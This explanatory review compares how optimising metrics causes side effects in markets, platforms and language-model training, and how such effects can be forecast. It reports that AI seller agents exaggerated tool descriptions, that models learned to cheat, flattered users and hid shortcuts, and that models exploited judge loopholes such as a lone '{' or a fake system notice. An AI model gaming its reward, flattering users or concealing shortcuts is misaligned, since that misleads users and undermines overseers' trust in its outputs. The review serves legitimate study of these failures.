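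All five models that played the sellers wrote increasingly exaggerated tool descriptions, although nobody trained them to do this. With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild, and buyers found answers about as often as before, or more often. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied one another until the descriptions were nearly identical. Buyers then mostly picked whichever tool came first in a shuffled list, and their success on Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the rate expected from random choice.

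One of the Amazon tools was a database of sellers' contact details that could not answer any of the questions. After its Gemini agent described it as a source of product data, buyers chose it up to 53 times a round. The agent twice went back to an accurate description, and each time the selections stopped. Meanwhile, the most capable Amazon tool's share of choices fell from about 63% to 11%. The loss to vendors of good tools is an externality, because the other sellers' exaggerations made even accurate descriptions less useful.

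Tang and colleagues remedied this by adding a sentence telling the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools return. In the later rounds of a shorter rerun, buyers succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 41% under the original instruction. However, each vendor writes its own agent's instructions, and a vendor with a poor tool has little reason to include that sentence. The platform could solve this by publishing test results beside each description.

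### Simulated audiences and model judges

The tool market experiment has an advantage over the others because its buyers are the kind of software agents that choose tools in practice, and running the tools shows whether claims about them are true. Most of the other results rely on models to imitate people and on other models to judge honesty.

Simulated people may be too easy to persuade. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites evidence that simulated customers express only half as much resistance as real people who decline to buy. It also cites a review of more than 100 simulation studies, which found that simulations often get the direction of an effect right but are much less reliable about its size.

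El and Zou tested one of their results on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one from Llama before training and one from after text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This supports the simulation's estimate of how appealing the pitches were. But the participants spent no money and could not find out whether a product matched its description. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims, which would change what a model learned from them.

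Model judges can also be unreliable. In the bargaining study, one of the researchers rated 20 negotiations by hand, and the main judge gave exactly the same score only 27% of the time. That figure probably understates the judge's reliability, because the researchers deliberately included many negotiations on which the model judges disagreed. A model judge from another company ranked the 16 experiments by honesty in almost the same order as the main judge. The evidence that training for profit reduced honesty is therefore stronger than the evidence for any estimate of the size of the reduction.

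None of these experiments released a trained model to real customers and measured the harm, as researchers have done with real feeds. The closest evidence comes from a study of political persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompting up to 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

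The link between persuasion and inaccuracy is therefore not limited to simulated audiences, but the false claims may not have been what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gains in persuasion to the models' ability to find and use information quickly. A model may make more mistakes simply because it makes more factual claims in each answer.

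## Do markets, platforms and model training share one structure?

Profit, engagement and reward rarely coincide as closely as they do for a shop that trains a model on its own sales. Usually they are separate numbers in separate systems. Several researchers nevertheless argue that such systems cause harm in the same way. Pieced together from their different versions, the argument has four premises:

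1. Each system pushes a metric upwards.
2. The metric leaves out things that people value.
3. Those things compete with the metric for limited resources, or the highest-scoring options tend to have less of them.
4. Nothing corrects the drift in time.

If all four conditions hold, the omitted values decline as the metric rises, whether the system consists of firms, posts or the parameters of a model. Hardly anyone disputes that these systems optimise metrics or that the metrics are incomplete. Omitted values compete with the metric in some cases but not in others. In India, for example, pupils improved even in subjects that earned their teachers no bonus. Most of the disagreement is about correction, because the people who can stop the decline, and their reasons for doing so, differ between domains.

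### Rats' tails and peacocks' tails

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi who feared an outbreak of plague offered a reward for dead rats, and later for rats' tails. Rats without tails were soon running through the city, and some residents bred rats for the reward. When the officials ended the scheme, people released the rats they had bred and the rat population surged. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that this episode has the same structure as teaching to the test, drug addiction and the evolution of showy plumage. They call this shared structure *proxy failure*.

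In their terms, a *regulator* is anything with an apparent goal that rewards or selects *agents* according to a proxy. The regulator can be a government, a market or a population of peahens, and the agents need not understand what is happening. Some marsupials, for example, give birth to more young than they have teats, and the newborns race to reach one. Speed is a proxy for health, but a weak newborn that puts its growth into strong forearms can beat a healthier rival.

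John and colleagues argue that regulators can rarely do without proxies, because they cannot observe most goals directly, cannot foresee every consequence and have to rank their options on one scale. A proxy comes under pressure if the score has consequences for the agents and they can raise it without serving the goal, but it need not fail. Bankruptcy, for instance, removes firms that reward their staff for the wrong things, which limits how far a firm's internal metrics can drift from its goals.

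The article lists 24 examples from government, AI, society, ecology and neuroscience. They show that the pattern is widespread, but not how often proxies fail, because the researchers were collecting failures. John and colleagues say that one of their central hypotheses, that failure becomes more likely as a system grows more complex, still needs rigorous testing. The journal printed 20 commentaries with the article. In their reply, *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) wrote that the commentaries confirmed that the disparate cases reflect one core phenomenon. It is encouraging that experts in several fields recognise the pattern, but this is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

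### Conviction and competition

One member of that team, the neuroscientist Oliver Braganza, had already simulated people competing on a metric. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2019) represents the metric and the goal as two arrows with an angle *G* between them. Each person's way of working, or practice, is a third arrow at an angle θ from the metric. A person who puts in effort *e* adds *e* × cos θ to the metric and *e* × cos(*G* − θ) to the goal.

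The cosine of *G* measures how well the metric captures the goal, much as in Gibbons's model of bonuses. When *G* is 45 degrees, someone who pursues only the metric contributes 71% as much to the goal as someone who puts the same effort into the goal alone. When *G* is above 90 degrees, pursuing only the metric harms the goal.

People in the simulation weigh the satisfaction of serving the goal and the prospect of a high rank against the burden of effort, which grows with the square of effort. In each round, low scorers risk elimination, and a near-copy of a successful competitor replaces each one eliminated.

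If everyone worked equally hard, selection would favour people who pursued only the metric. When the goal is 45 degrees from the metric, someone devoted to the goal needs 41% more effort to reach the same score, which doubles the burden on them. But people who believe in their work also work harder, which raises their score. If satisfaction were the only motive, effort would be proportional to cos(*G* − θ), and the score to cos θ × cos(*G* − θ). The score would then be highest halfway between the metric and the goal, where, at 45 degrees, it is 21% higher than at either end. A desire for rank moves this peak back towards the metric. In the full simulation, the final level of corruption depends on the angle and on the strength of people's convictions. Fiercer competition mainly makes corruption reach that level sooner.

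Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, calls the outcome *lock-in*. People may share the goal and know that the metric is distorting their work, but competition limits how far they can act on this. Tan draws on the theory to argue that selection on proxies destroys variety. Braganza supports lock-in with a simulation and assumes that people's convictions limit the drift towards the proxy. This assumption matters for comparing the three domains because a mill owner or a journalist may have such convictions, but a post in a feed has none. Selection among posts therefore lacks this limit.

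### Missing terms in an objective

The AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research lab, works on AI, markets and bureaucracies together as large-scale systems. It has described some of the harm that markets do as a term missing from the objective they optimise. For example, a paper mill maximises profit, but society would prefer it to maximise profit minus damage to the river. The Institute does not conclude that societies should abolish markets, and it warns that taxes and regulations can also fail through Goodhart's law, as a badly chosen reward can.

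Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, write the missing terms out. If an organisation chooses a plan *x* to minimise its cost *f*(*x*), they would have it minimise

*f*(*x*) + γ*E*⁻(*x*) − δ*E*⁺(*x*)

instead, where *E*⁻ is the harm to people the calculation ignored, *E*⁺ is the benefit to them, and γ and δ are weights. In their example, a company assigns time slots at the water cooler to reduce waiting, and its staff stop having the chance conversations that helped them work together. Suppose the slots save $100 a day and the lost collaboration costs $150. With γ = 1 the company would drop the plan, but with γ = 0.5 it would count only $75 of the harm and go ahead.

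Nokhiz and colleagues add taxes and subsidies at a second level, and monitoring and long-term planning above that. They think economic tools alone are too narrow because harms can reinforce themselves, as when poor morale leads to worse morale. Their formula fits all three domains only because it doesn't specify whom a plan affects or by how much, which is the hard part to work out. If a tax covered a harm that an organisation already counts in full, the organisation would also be counting that harm twice.

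| | Markets | Platforms | Model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Profit | Predicted engagement | Reward |
| Optimiser | Managers, and competition between firms | Ranking software, engineers and people who write posts | The training procedure |
| Omitted value | Clean air, or quality that buyers cannot judge | Users' time, civility, accuracy | Frankness, or openness about shortcuts |
| Who bears the loss | Neighbours, later generations, some customers | Users first, then non-users | Developers and users first, then outsiders |
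| Corrective force | Laws, taxes, lawsuits, bargains | Surveys, complaints, users leaving | Held-out tests, complaints, withdrawal of the model |

### A market has no designer

Critics of the missing-term view object that a market consists of people trading for their own reasons, so there is no code in which anyone could add a term to its objective. They attribute market failures to the cost of making deals and to strategic traps, like that of the two competing firms that both pollute.

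One reply is that selection does not require a designer, since a polluting mill can outgrow a cleaner rival without anyone intending it. *A market is a neural network* goes further and compares the flow of money to backpropagation, the training procedure that works backwards from a network's output to find how each part affected it, and then adjusts every part. Customers' money similarly flows back from shops to manufacturers to mines and leads each firm to change how much it produces. The essay says the analogy could probably be made mathematically exact but concedes that the sketch ignores externalities. It also leaves open whether satisfying consumers amounts to maximising any well-defined function.

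In economic theory, a market outcome maximises a weighted sum of everyone's satisfaction if the conditions of the first welfare theorem and some further assumptions about people's preferences hold. But the weights depend on who owns what, so nobody chose them, and they change whenever wealth changes hands. In model training, by contrast, a developer can read and edit the reward function.

The critics are therefore right that "the market's objective" is a figure of speech. A developer can change a model's training directly by adding a term to the reward, but in a market the term has to enter every firm's profit at once, as the example of the two polluting firms showed. Markets also have an advantage, because a mill and a fishery can sometimes settle the damage by bargaining, as Coase argued. Bargaining is not possible between the posts in a feed or the answers in a training run.

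### When outsiders bear the loss

A bad proxy often harms whoever set it, whereas an externality harms other people. John and colleagues use this difference to explain why firms survive despite using flawed metrics. If a sales department pays staff by the number of calls they make, staff may cut promising calls short. Revenue then falls, and either a manager changes the rule or the firm eventually goes bankrupt. John and colleagues call this chain of control a *proxy cascade*. It protects profit, but it does not prevent harm that leaves the firm's profit unchanged, such as damage to a river.

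John and colleagues treat pollution as a proxy failure of the market as a whole, with profit as the proxy and public welfare as the goal. This account holds only if the market has that goal. Pernu (2024) argues in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems* that whether a proxy fails depends on the observer's viewpoint. For a mill's owners, profit is close to a perfect metric. In their reply, John and colleagues accept that every failure is relative to a chosen regulator and goal. Braganza argues that a society implies some goal by maintaining a competitive system, but he allows that the stated goal may be only a public justification.

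Nokhiz and colleagues avoid the problem by counting anyone the calculation ignores as an outsider, even an employee of the organisation. This makes the three domains look more alike. But, like other broad definitions of an externality, it obscures whether the people who can stop a harm have a reason to do so. The water-cooler company, for example, has a reason to fix its mistake because it loses by it, and it will probably notice.

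A platform can know about a harm and still have a reason not to reduce it. In a commentary on John and colleagues' article, the psychologist Claire Robertson and colleagues cite reports that Meta considered demoting content that was "bad for the world" but decided against it because doing so reduced the time people spent on its platforms.

In another commentary, Jakob Kapeller and colleagues question whether optimisation is always what spoils the proxy. Scientific publishers earn profit margins of 20% to 40%, partly because they don't pay the researchers who write and review their articles. Profit would be a poor measure of what these publishers contribute even if nobody had tried to maximise it. John and colleagues responded by distinguishing *open* failure, in which the proxy is poor for reasons other than optimisation, from *closed* failure, in which optimising the proxy makes it worse.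 They suggest that relying more heavily on the proxy may help in an open failure but tends to aggravate a closed one.

This advice does not suit pollution. Over-optimised reward models are a closed failure, but pollution is mainly an open one because profit never accounted for the river's condition. Pursuing more profit makes the river dirtier if dirtier methods are more profitable, even if the metric has not deteriorated. The direction of the side effect depends on how the omitted value varies with the score.

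### People respond and parameters do not

People respond to a metric, sometimes by gaming it. The management scholar Mihnea Moldoveanu gives the example of a salesperson who earns a quarterly commission of 10% on the first million dollars of sales, 15% on the second and 20% on anything more. Someone who sells $4 million in a year earns $400,000 if the sales are spread evenly across the quarters, but $650,000 if they are all booked in one. Moldoveanu argues that employees usually have this kind of advantage over their employers, who hire them because they know the task better.

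People also resist optimisation in markets and on platforms, which a model's parameters cannot do during training. Residents reported road closures to keep Waze's traffic off their streets, and Braganza's competitors avoid fully corrupt practices out of conviction. Robertson and colleagues want platforms to make resistance easier by moving the option to see less of something out of hidden menus.

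John and colleagues' account allows for this, because it covers passive agents such as embryos and connections in the brain. But it only shows that drift can happen without a response, and the objection is about what stops the drift. In model training, the resistance has to come from people outside the system, who often see nothing until the run is over. Jose and Stastny's models learned to cheat within 24 training steps, whereas the neighbours of a polluted river may have years to notice the damage and organise. The difference is smaller after a model is released. For example, OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery within three days of the update.

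### Harm that spreads inside a model

The evidence from markets and platforms includes nothing like the finding that training models on insecure code led them to give malicious answers about unrelated subjects. The closest parallel may be corporate culture. John and colleagues mention the American bank Wells Fargo, where strong sales incentives led staff to open accounts without customers' knowledge. But this fraud directly raised the sales figures that the bank rewarded, so it is ordinary gaming of a metric.

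A new firm that copies everything a successful one does may also copy habits that nobody rewards, but only habits the successful firm already had. The models' training examples, by contrast, contained only insecure code. A real analogue would be a company that pays a team bonuses for a harmful practice and finds that its members also behave worse in work that earns no bonus. Researchers could test this with people. For now, a shared internal representation explains side effects only in model training.

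### Comparing the remedies

If the three domains share a structure, a remedy that works in one should work in the others for the same reason. Penalising harm in proportion to its size comes closest to passing this test. In the earlier example of plain, angry and fabricated posts, average falsehood rose from 0.10 to 0.82 at a pressure of 3. If the platform deducts 2.5 points from a post's score for each unit of falsehood, the score of a fabricated post falls from 3 to 0.5, and average falsehood ends at 0.13. The calculation would be the same for a model's possible answers, or for firms that grow in line with their profits and pay a tax on the harm they do.

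In all three settings, the charge can also fail by favouring harm that goes undetected. If the platform cannot detect half of the fabricated posts, those posts keep their score of 3 and take over the feed. Falsehood then ends at 0.87, slightly worse than with no charge, because the deduction has held back angry but mostly true posts that would have competed with the fabrications. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning similarly favoured shortcuts that the model did not mention. *A market is a neural network* gives the market example of Volkswagen, which wrote software to deceive emissions tests.

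Markets, platforms and model training differ in who has a reason to impose the charge. A developer whose users want honest answers has a commercial reason to penalise false ones. A mill has no such reason to tax itself, and a platform may have little reason to protect non-users. A government that imposes the charge instead needs an estimate of the damage. Economists can estimate the damage from a ton of sulphur dioxide, but none of the feed experiments put a monetary value on the harm from a hostile post.

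Adding measures changes the score, as a charge does, so it has similar strengths and weaknesses. John and colleagues point out that several measures combined into one score are still a single metric, though the faults in one may offset those in another. An added measure can also do harm, as users' ratings probably did in the GPT-4o update. It also gives agents something new to exploit, which leads to a cycle of further revision and gaming that John and colleagues call the *proxy treadmill*.

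A commentary by Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues recommends keeping a varied and changing set of proxies. One way to keep measures separate is to give each a veto. An inspector can close a profitable mill, a platform can remove a high-scoring post, and a developer can block a release, as OpenAI has promised to do. However, *Building less-flawed metrics* lists confusion about the goal among the main causes of metric failure, and adding measures cannot resolve that confusion. People disagree more about the purpose of a market than about the purpose of a coding assistant.

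The three domains differ in how much control anyone has over the pressure to optimise. A developer can stop training early or strengthen the penalty for drift, but nobody controls the pressure in a market. Weaker competition across a whole industry might only delay the outcome, since in Braganza's simulation it mainly slows the drift without changing where it ends. A platform can change its own ranking but cannot stop writers competing for attention or users moving to other apps.

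Revising the metric has the most unequal results because how much can be undone differs between domains. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day because a saved copy of a model's parameters preserves what the model had learned. When researchers switched X users to a chronological feed, they kept following the accounts they had begun to follow under the old ranking. A carbon tax does not remove the carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere.

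Optimisation therefore produces side effects in the same way in all three domains. In each, selection and displacement favour whatever raises the metric, and the same arithmetic shows how a charge or an added measure changes the outcome. However, markets have a designer with an objective only by analogy, and the spread of misconduct through a model has no known counterpart in markets or platforms. Correction depends on who bears the loss, who can act and what they can reverse, which differ even between two firms or two platforms. Someone who knows how an omitted value varies with the metric can use the same method in any of the three domains to forecast which way that value will first move, but they need to study the particular system to forecast how long the harm will last.

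## What counts as predicting a side effect

A side effect is predictable if someone can forecast it before the optimisation begins and more accurately than a simple rule would. Anyone who claims to have predicted one therefore has to state which feature of it they forecast, what they knew at the time and which simple rule they beat.

### Five things to predict

*Occurrence* is whether an unmeasured value changes by more than a stated threshold. *Direction* is whether it rises or falls, and *size* is how much it changes at a given optimisation pressure. *Onset* is the pressure at which the change first passes the threshold. The *bearer* is whoever gains or loses, such as users or people who never visit the site.

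A forecast can succeed on only some of these. In the earlier example of plain, angry and fabricated posts, suppose the platform sets a threshold of 0.1 for a change in average falsehood and plans to run the feed at a pressure of 3.

| What to predict | Covariance rule's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Change above 0.1 | Change above 0.1 |
| Direction | Up | Up |
| Size at pressure 3 | 0.345 | 0.718 |
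| Onset | Pressure of 0.87 | Pressure of 0.63 |
| Bearer | None | Depends on who reads and acts on the posts |

The rule again predicts the direction correctly but not the size. It also predicts the onset too late, so a platform that waited until 0.87 to check would miss the actual onset. The rule cannot identify who bears the side effect, because its only inputs are the posts' scores and traits.

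### What the forecaster knows

A forecaster who knows only the metric can list what it leaves out, but often cannot tell whether each omitted value will rise or fall. The forecaster can calculate covariances between the metric and omitted values from data collected before the optimisation, such as a sample of posts with their scores and accuracy ratings. These data contain little about how people will respond to the metric, and researchers have proved that some questions about those responses cannot be answered from records collected without intervening.

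Smaller trial runs, with less pressure, fewer users or a smaller model, capture some of the response. But they can mislead. In the example feed, anger rose at low pressure but fell at high pressure. Trial runs also take more resources than the other kinds of information, so comparing forecasters is fair only if they had the same kind.

The forecaster must not already know the result, which is hard to guarantee with a language model trained on much of the internet. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested models only on papers first released after each model's reported knowledge cutoff, and excluded any whose findings had appeared earlier in talks, abstracts or the press.

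### Explanations after the fact

A theory predicts a side effect only if it rules out some outcome in advance. Output bonuses raised the defect rate in Chinese factories, and displacement explains this because workers shifted effort from quality to quantity. Test bonuses in India improved results in unrewarded subjects, and this is explained by reading and arithmetic helping students in other subjects. Both explanations are reasonable, but anyone free to choose between them after seeing the results could have explained the opposite results just as well.

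People also misjudge how much they could have foreseen. In an experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants rated the actual outcome about 61% likely when told to judge in hindsight and about 50% likely when told to judge in foresight. By contrast, people in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them, but their memories of their own forecasts still shifted towards what had happened. A dated record is therefore much better evidence of what a company's staff expected than asking them afterwards.

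A record of forecasts also guards against people falsely claiming that they expected no effect. On the website of the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of study results, one researcher says that recorded forecasts help when people see a small effect and say "we never thought that would work".

### A fair test

Researchers in medicine and psychology deal with this problem through *preregistration*, publishing their plan and predictions before collecting data. These predictions usually give only a direction, according to *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research* (2022), so a test of side effects has to require more than that. The test would have six steps.

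1. List the held-out measures. For trials of programmes that try to change behaviour, Papaioannou, Hamer-Kiwacz and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions*, advise researchers to work out how the programme could do harm, search for harms from similar programmes and consult the people involved. The list should include outsiders. One school programme they describe recruited existing groups of friends, which isolated pupils outside those groups.

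2. Freeze the predictions. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, propose doing this in two stages. Before building a forecasting model, researchers record the outcome, the scoring rule and the baseline. Before testing it, they record the finished model and any changes of plan. When Hofman and colleagues tried this with six doctoral students, three said they would respond to a disappointing result in ways that meant going back to the test data, which would make the final score too favourable.

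3. Run the optimisation at several levels of pressure, with a control. Onset cannot be tested with a single level. The control matters because harmless training also changes a model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, trained models on ordinary questions and answers about subjects such as astronomy, and counted a rise in misbehaviour only if it exceeded the drift from that kind of training.

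4. Measure everything on the list in the same way in every run, including the control. If researchers see one group more often than the other, they will probably record more harm in it. Whoever takes the measurements should not know the forecasts.

5. Score the predictions by the rules fixed in step 2.

6. Report the misses. The researchers behind *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) published a record of every prediction they had registered, half of which turned out to be wrong. Twice, a diagnostic had ranked systems correctly on the property it measured but failed to predict the consequence they expected from it. A reader who saw only the successes would have trusted the diagnostic too much.

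### Scoring

In an invented example, two forecasters predict by how many percentage points each of four kinds of bad answer will increase. A baseline predicts 4 points for each because that was the average increase in earlier runs.

| Harm | Actual rise | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| False claims | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Coercion | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
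| Padding | 9 | 4.5 | 8 | 4 |
| **Rank correlation** | | **1.0** | **0.8** | **none** |
| **Average error** | | **2.0** | **1.0** | **2.5** |

*Rank correlation* compares the order of the predictions with the order of the outcomes. If *d* is the difference between a harm's predicted and actual rank, and there are *n* harms without ties, it equals

1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The rank correlation is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a reversed one. Both forecasters and the baseline correctly predict the direction of every effect. Forecaster A also ranks the harms correctly, but is off by half on the size of each. Forecaster B swaps the two smallest harms but is closer on size. A developer deciding which harm to monitor first would prefer A, while a regulator setting a tax would prefer B.

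*Calibration* applies to forecasts that include a probability. If a forecaster gives many side effects an 80% chance, about 80% of them should occur. For predictions of size, Vivalt asked each language model for a range with an 80% chance of containing the result. The ranges from five of the six models contained the result 75% to 83% of the time, but those from the oldest model contained it only 65% of the time.

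Calibration alone is not enough. In Chen and colleagues' test cases, about 22% of the possible misbehaviours emerged. Someone who gave every case a 22% chance would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell a dangerous dataset from a safe one. The *Brier score* rewards both calibration and telling cases apart. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the effect occurs and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and always answering 22% would score about 0.17 here.

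The same model can look accurate or inaccurate depending on how its predictions are scored. Hofman and colleagues describe forecasts of how widely social media posts would spread. Predictions of whether a post would be shared at least ten times were close to 100% accurate, because hardly any posts were shared that often. With the same data and model, predictions of the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation.

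### Beating a baseline

The simplest baseline for predicting side effects is to assume that every listed harm rises. This would have been right in 18 of El and Zou's 20 comparisons, so a forecasting tool that got 17 right would do worse than the baseline.

Even a perfect score on El and Zou's results would prove little. The rule's two exceptions were both falls in disinformation in Llama's social media posts, under different training methods. If each pair of model and harm is counted once, the rule is right in nine cases out of ten, so a perfect tool would beat it by only one case. A rule that is right 90% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 28 independent cases right in a row, so a tool would have to get at least 29 right without an error to rule out luck at the 5% level. El and Zou's ten pairs come from only two models, so they count as fewer than ten independent cases.

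*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a more worrying example, in which ten papers each find that an AI system is not scheming but all rely on the same unproven assumption. If that assumption is wrong, all ten may be wrong. To handle related results, Vivalt averages the errors within each paper before averaging across papers, so a paper with 100 outcomes counts no more than one with five.

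The right baseline also depends on how researchers chose the list. El and Zou tested for harms they had reason to suspect, which favours the rule of predicting that everything rises. Chen and colleagues paired each dataset with many kinds of misbehaviour, most of which did not emerge, so always answering "no" was right about 78% of the time. A list that includes values likely to improve or stay the same is a harder test for both rules.

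For predictions of size, a convenient measure of skill is

1 − (forecaster's error / baseline's error),

which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than the baseline. The newest model in Vivalt's study had an average squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting zero. Its skill was therefore about 0.39 against the first baseline and 0.47 against the second.

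### How well experts and language models predict experiments

Few researchers have tested forecasts of side effects, but many have tested forecasts of experiments. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts of 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast predicted quite well which effects would be larger. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) also found that the scientists overestimated effects and never consistently outperformed simple rules. An expert panel's forecasts therefore need to be compared with a baseline, just as a computer program's do.

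Language models now do about as well as groups of people on some of these tasks. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with the 469 actual effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but were systematically too large.

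Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, seem to have found the opposite error. They asked five models how 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, but its predictions explained only half of the variation in the results. For changes that improved the score by two standard deviations, it predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations on average. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large effects.

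That conclusion depends on starting from the result. A large result usually includes some luck that nobody could have foreseen, so even an ideal forecaster will seem too cautious about it. For the same reason, an inquiry that looks only at known disasters will find that most earlier warnings were too mild. A developer, however, has to start from the forecast. The slope of actual change on predicted change is the share of variation explained divided by the slope that Bansal and colleagues report, or 0.49/0.61, which is about 0.8. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8 standard deviations, so its forecasts were somewhat too large.

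These studies probably make side effects look easier to predict than they are, because they cover outcomes that researchers chose to measure. Vivalt drew 14,103 questions from the researchers' plans but could use only 1,459, mainly because most did not match a single clear result in the finished papers. The models have done much worse at predicting actual side effects. Chen and colleagues gave them a training dataset and asked whether training on it would produce a particular kind of misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%, when guessing would score 50%.

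### Effects nobody listed

A test with a fixed list of side effects gives no credit for predicting unlisted effects or penalty for missing them, though they may be the most harmful. One way to look for unlisted effects in language models is *model diffing*, which systematically compares two models, such as the same model before and after training. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 real user requests. Another language model described how each pair of answers differed, software grouped similar descriptions, and a judge checked the resulting hypotheses on 500 new requests.

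In one test, training on risky financial advice also shortened a model's answers from an average of 496 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 68. The comparison found this change without being set up to look at length. In another test, the researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found an undocumented increase in the share of answers with tables, from 0.7% to 13.9%.

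The method missed the main effect in a third test, where training had taught a model to assume that its user was a woman. The model never stated this assumption in its answers to the 1,000 requests, few of which gave it any reason to. The method would also miss misbehaviour that occurs only in response to a particular cue if no request contained that cue. Kempf and colleagues note that their evaluation covers only the differences the method finds, so it cannot measure how many the method missed.

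Looking inside the models may help. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token, which can reveal the effects of training even on unrelated text. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares internal features instead, and recommends this as a first step in finding "unknown unknowns", before other tests. But a feature found in a trained model may not have come from the training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a partial solution, which is to change the model and the text separately and then together. Features that appear only when both are new probably came from the training.

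On platforms and in markets, researchers can ask people about side effects. Papaioannou and colleagues suggest asking participants an open question about whether anything worried them, and asking the control group too, because people have worries that the programme did not cause. Open questions miss a lot. *Eliciting harms data from trial participants* (Allen, Barnes and colleagues, 2011) reports that in drug trials in South Africa and Tanzania, a checklist detected more health problems and treatments than a general question, and long interviews detected more still. *How experiences become data* adds that no checklist can cover everything people forget or consider irrelevant. It makes sense to ask the open question first, before the checklist suggests answers. Neither method reaches people outside the system unless researchers recruit them, and people cannot report a harm they have not noticed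 or do not connect with the platform.

An effect that turns up in this way does not count as predicted, but it can go on the list for the next test. A forecaster can also predict that something not on the list will change, without saying what. To test this, Chen and colleagues suggest withholding some kinds of misbehaviour while building a forecasting tool, then checking whether the tool still flags the datasets that cause them. The same test would work for a feed or a bonus scheme if researchers had measured more effects than they showed the forecaster. It would still be easier than the real problem, because someone had already thought of the withheld effects.

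## Predicting side effects of model training

A developer with a list of possible side effects can try to predict them before the training run. In 2026 researchers tested several methods for this. Some use the reward to score answers sampled from the starting model, while others examine the training data or try the same training on another model. Most of the tests used small models and looked for behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

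### Which flaw a model exploits first

Developers often use a language model to judge whether an answer earns a reward. Some of these judges wrongly accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to forecast which such weakness a model in training would exploit first.

A flawed answer can spread only if the model writes it and the judge rewards it. *Exposure* is therefore how often the starting model produces the flawed answer, multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Each training step in the experiment used 256 answers, so the expected number of rewards for a flaw per step is 256 times its exposure. Wei and colleagues measured how well persuasion strategies worked by correlating them with a juror's belief. Exposure also accounts for how often the model uses each strategy.

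The table shows two of the runs, each with a different judge.

| Run | Flawed answer | Produced | Accepted | Expected rewards per step | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 | 40 |
| A | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 | 50 |
| B | An empty claim that the answer is provably correct | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | 60 |
| B | A fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | never |

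For "{" the calculation is 256 × 0.0246 × 0.69, or about 4.3. Exposure correctly predicts which behaviour comes first in both runs. Testing only the judge in run A would have wrongly predicted "Thought process:", because the judge accepts it more often, and looking only at the model in run B would have wrongly predicted the fake notice.

In the main experiment, Lyu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in 36 runs, using seven judges. They counted a flaw as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 runs. The first flaw exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest production rate in only two. The 12 runs began from three starting models, so they are not 12 independent tests. However, the researchers also recorded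 forecasts before training for ten further runs, including the two in the table, and exposure correctly predicted the first flaw exploited in nine of them.

Exposure can also predict whether exploitation will occur. In the first 24 runs, no flaw with an exposure below 1.92 expected rewards per step took hold. This threshold correctly predicted whether any exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs with new judges.

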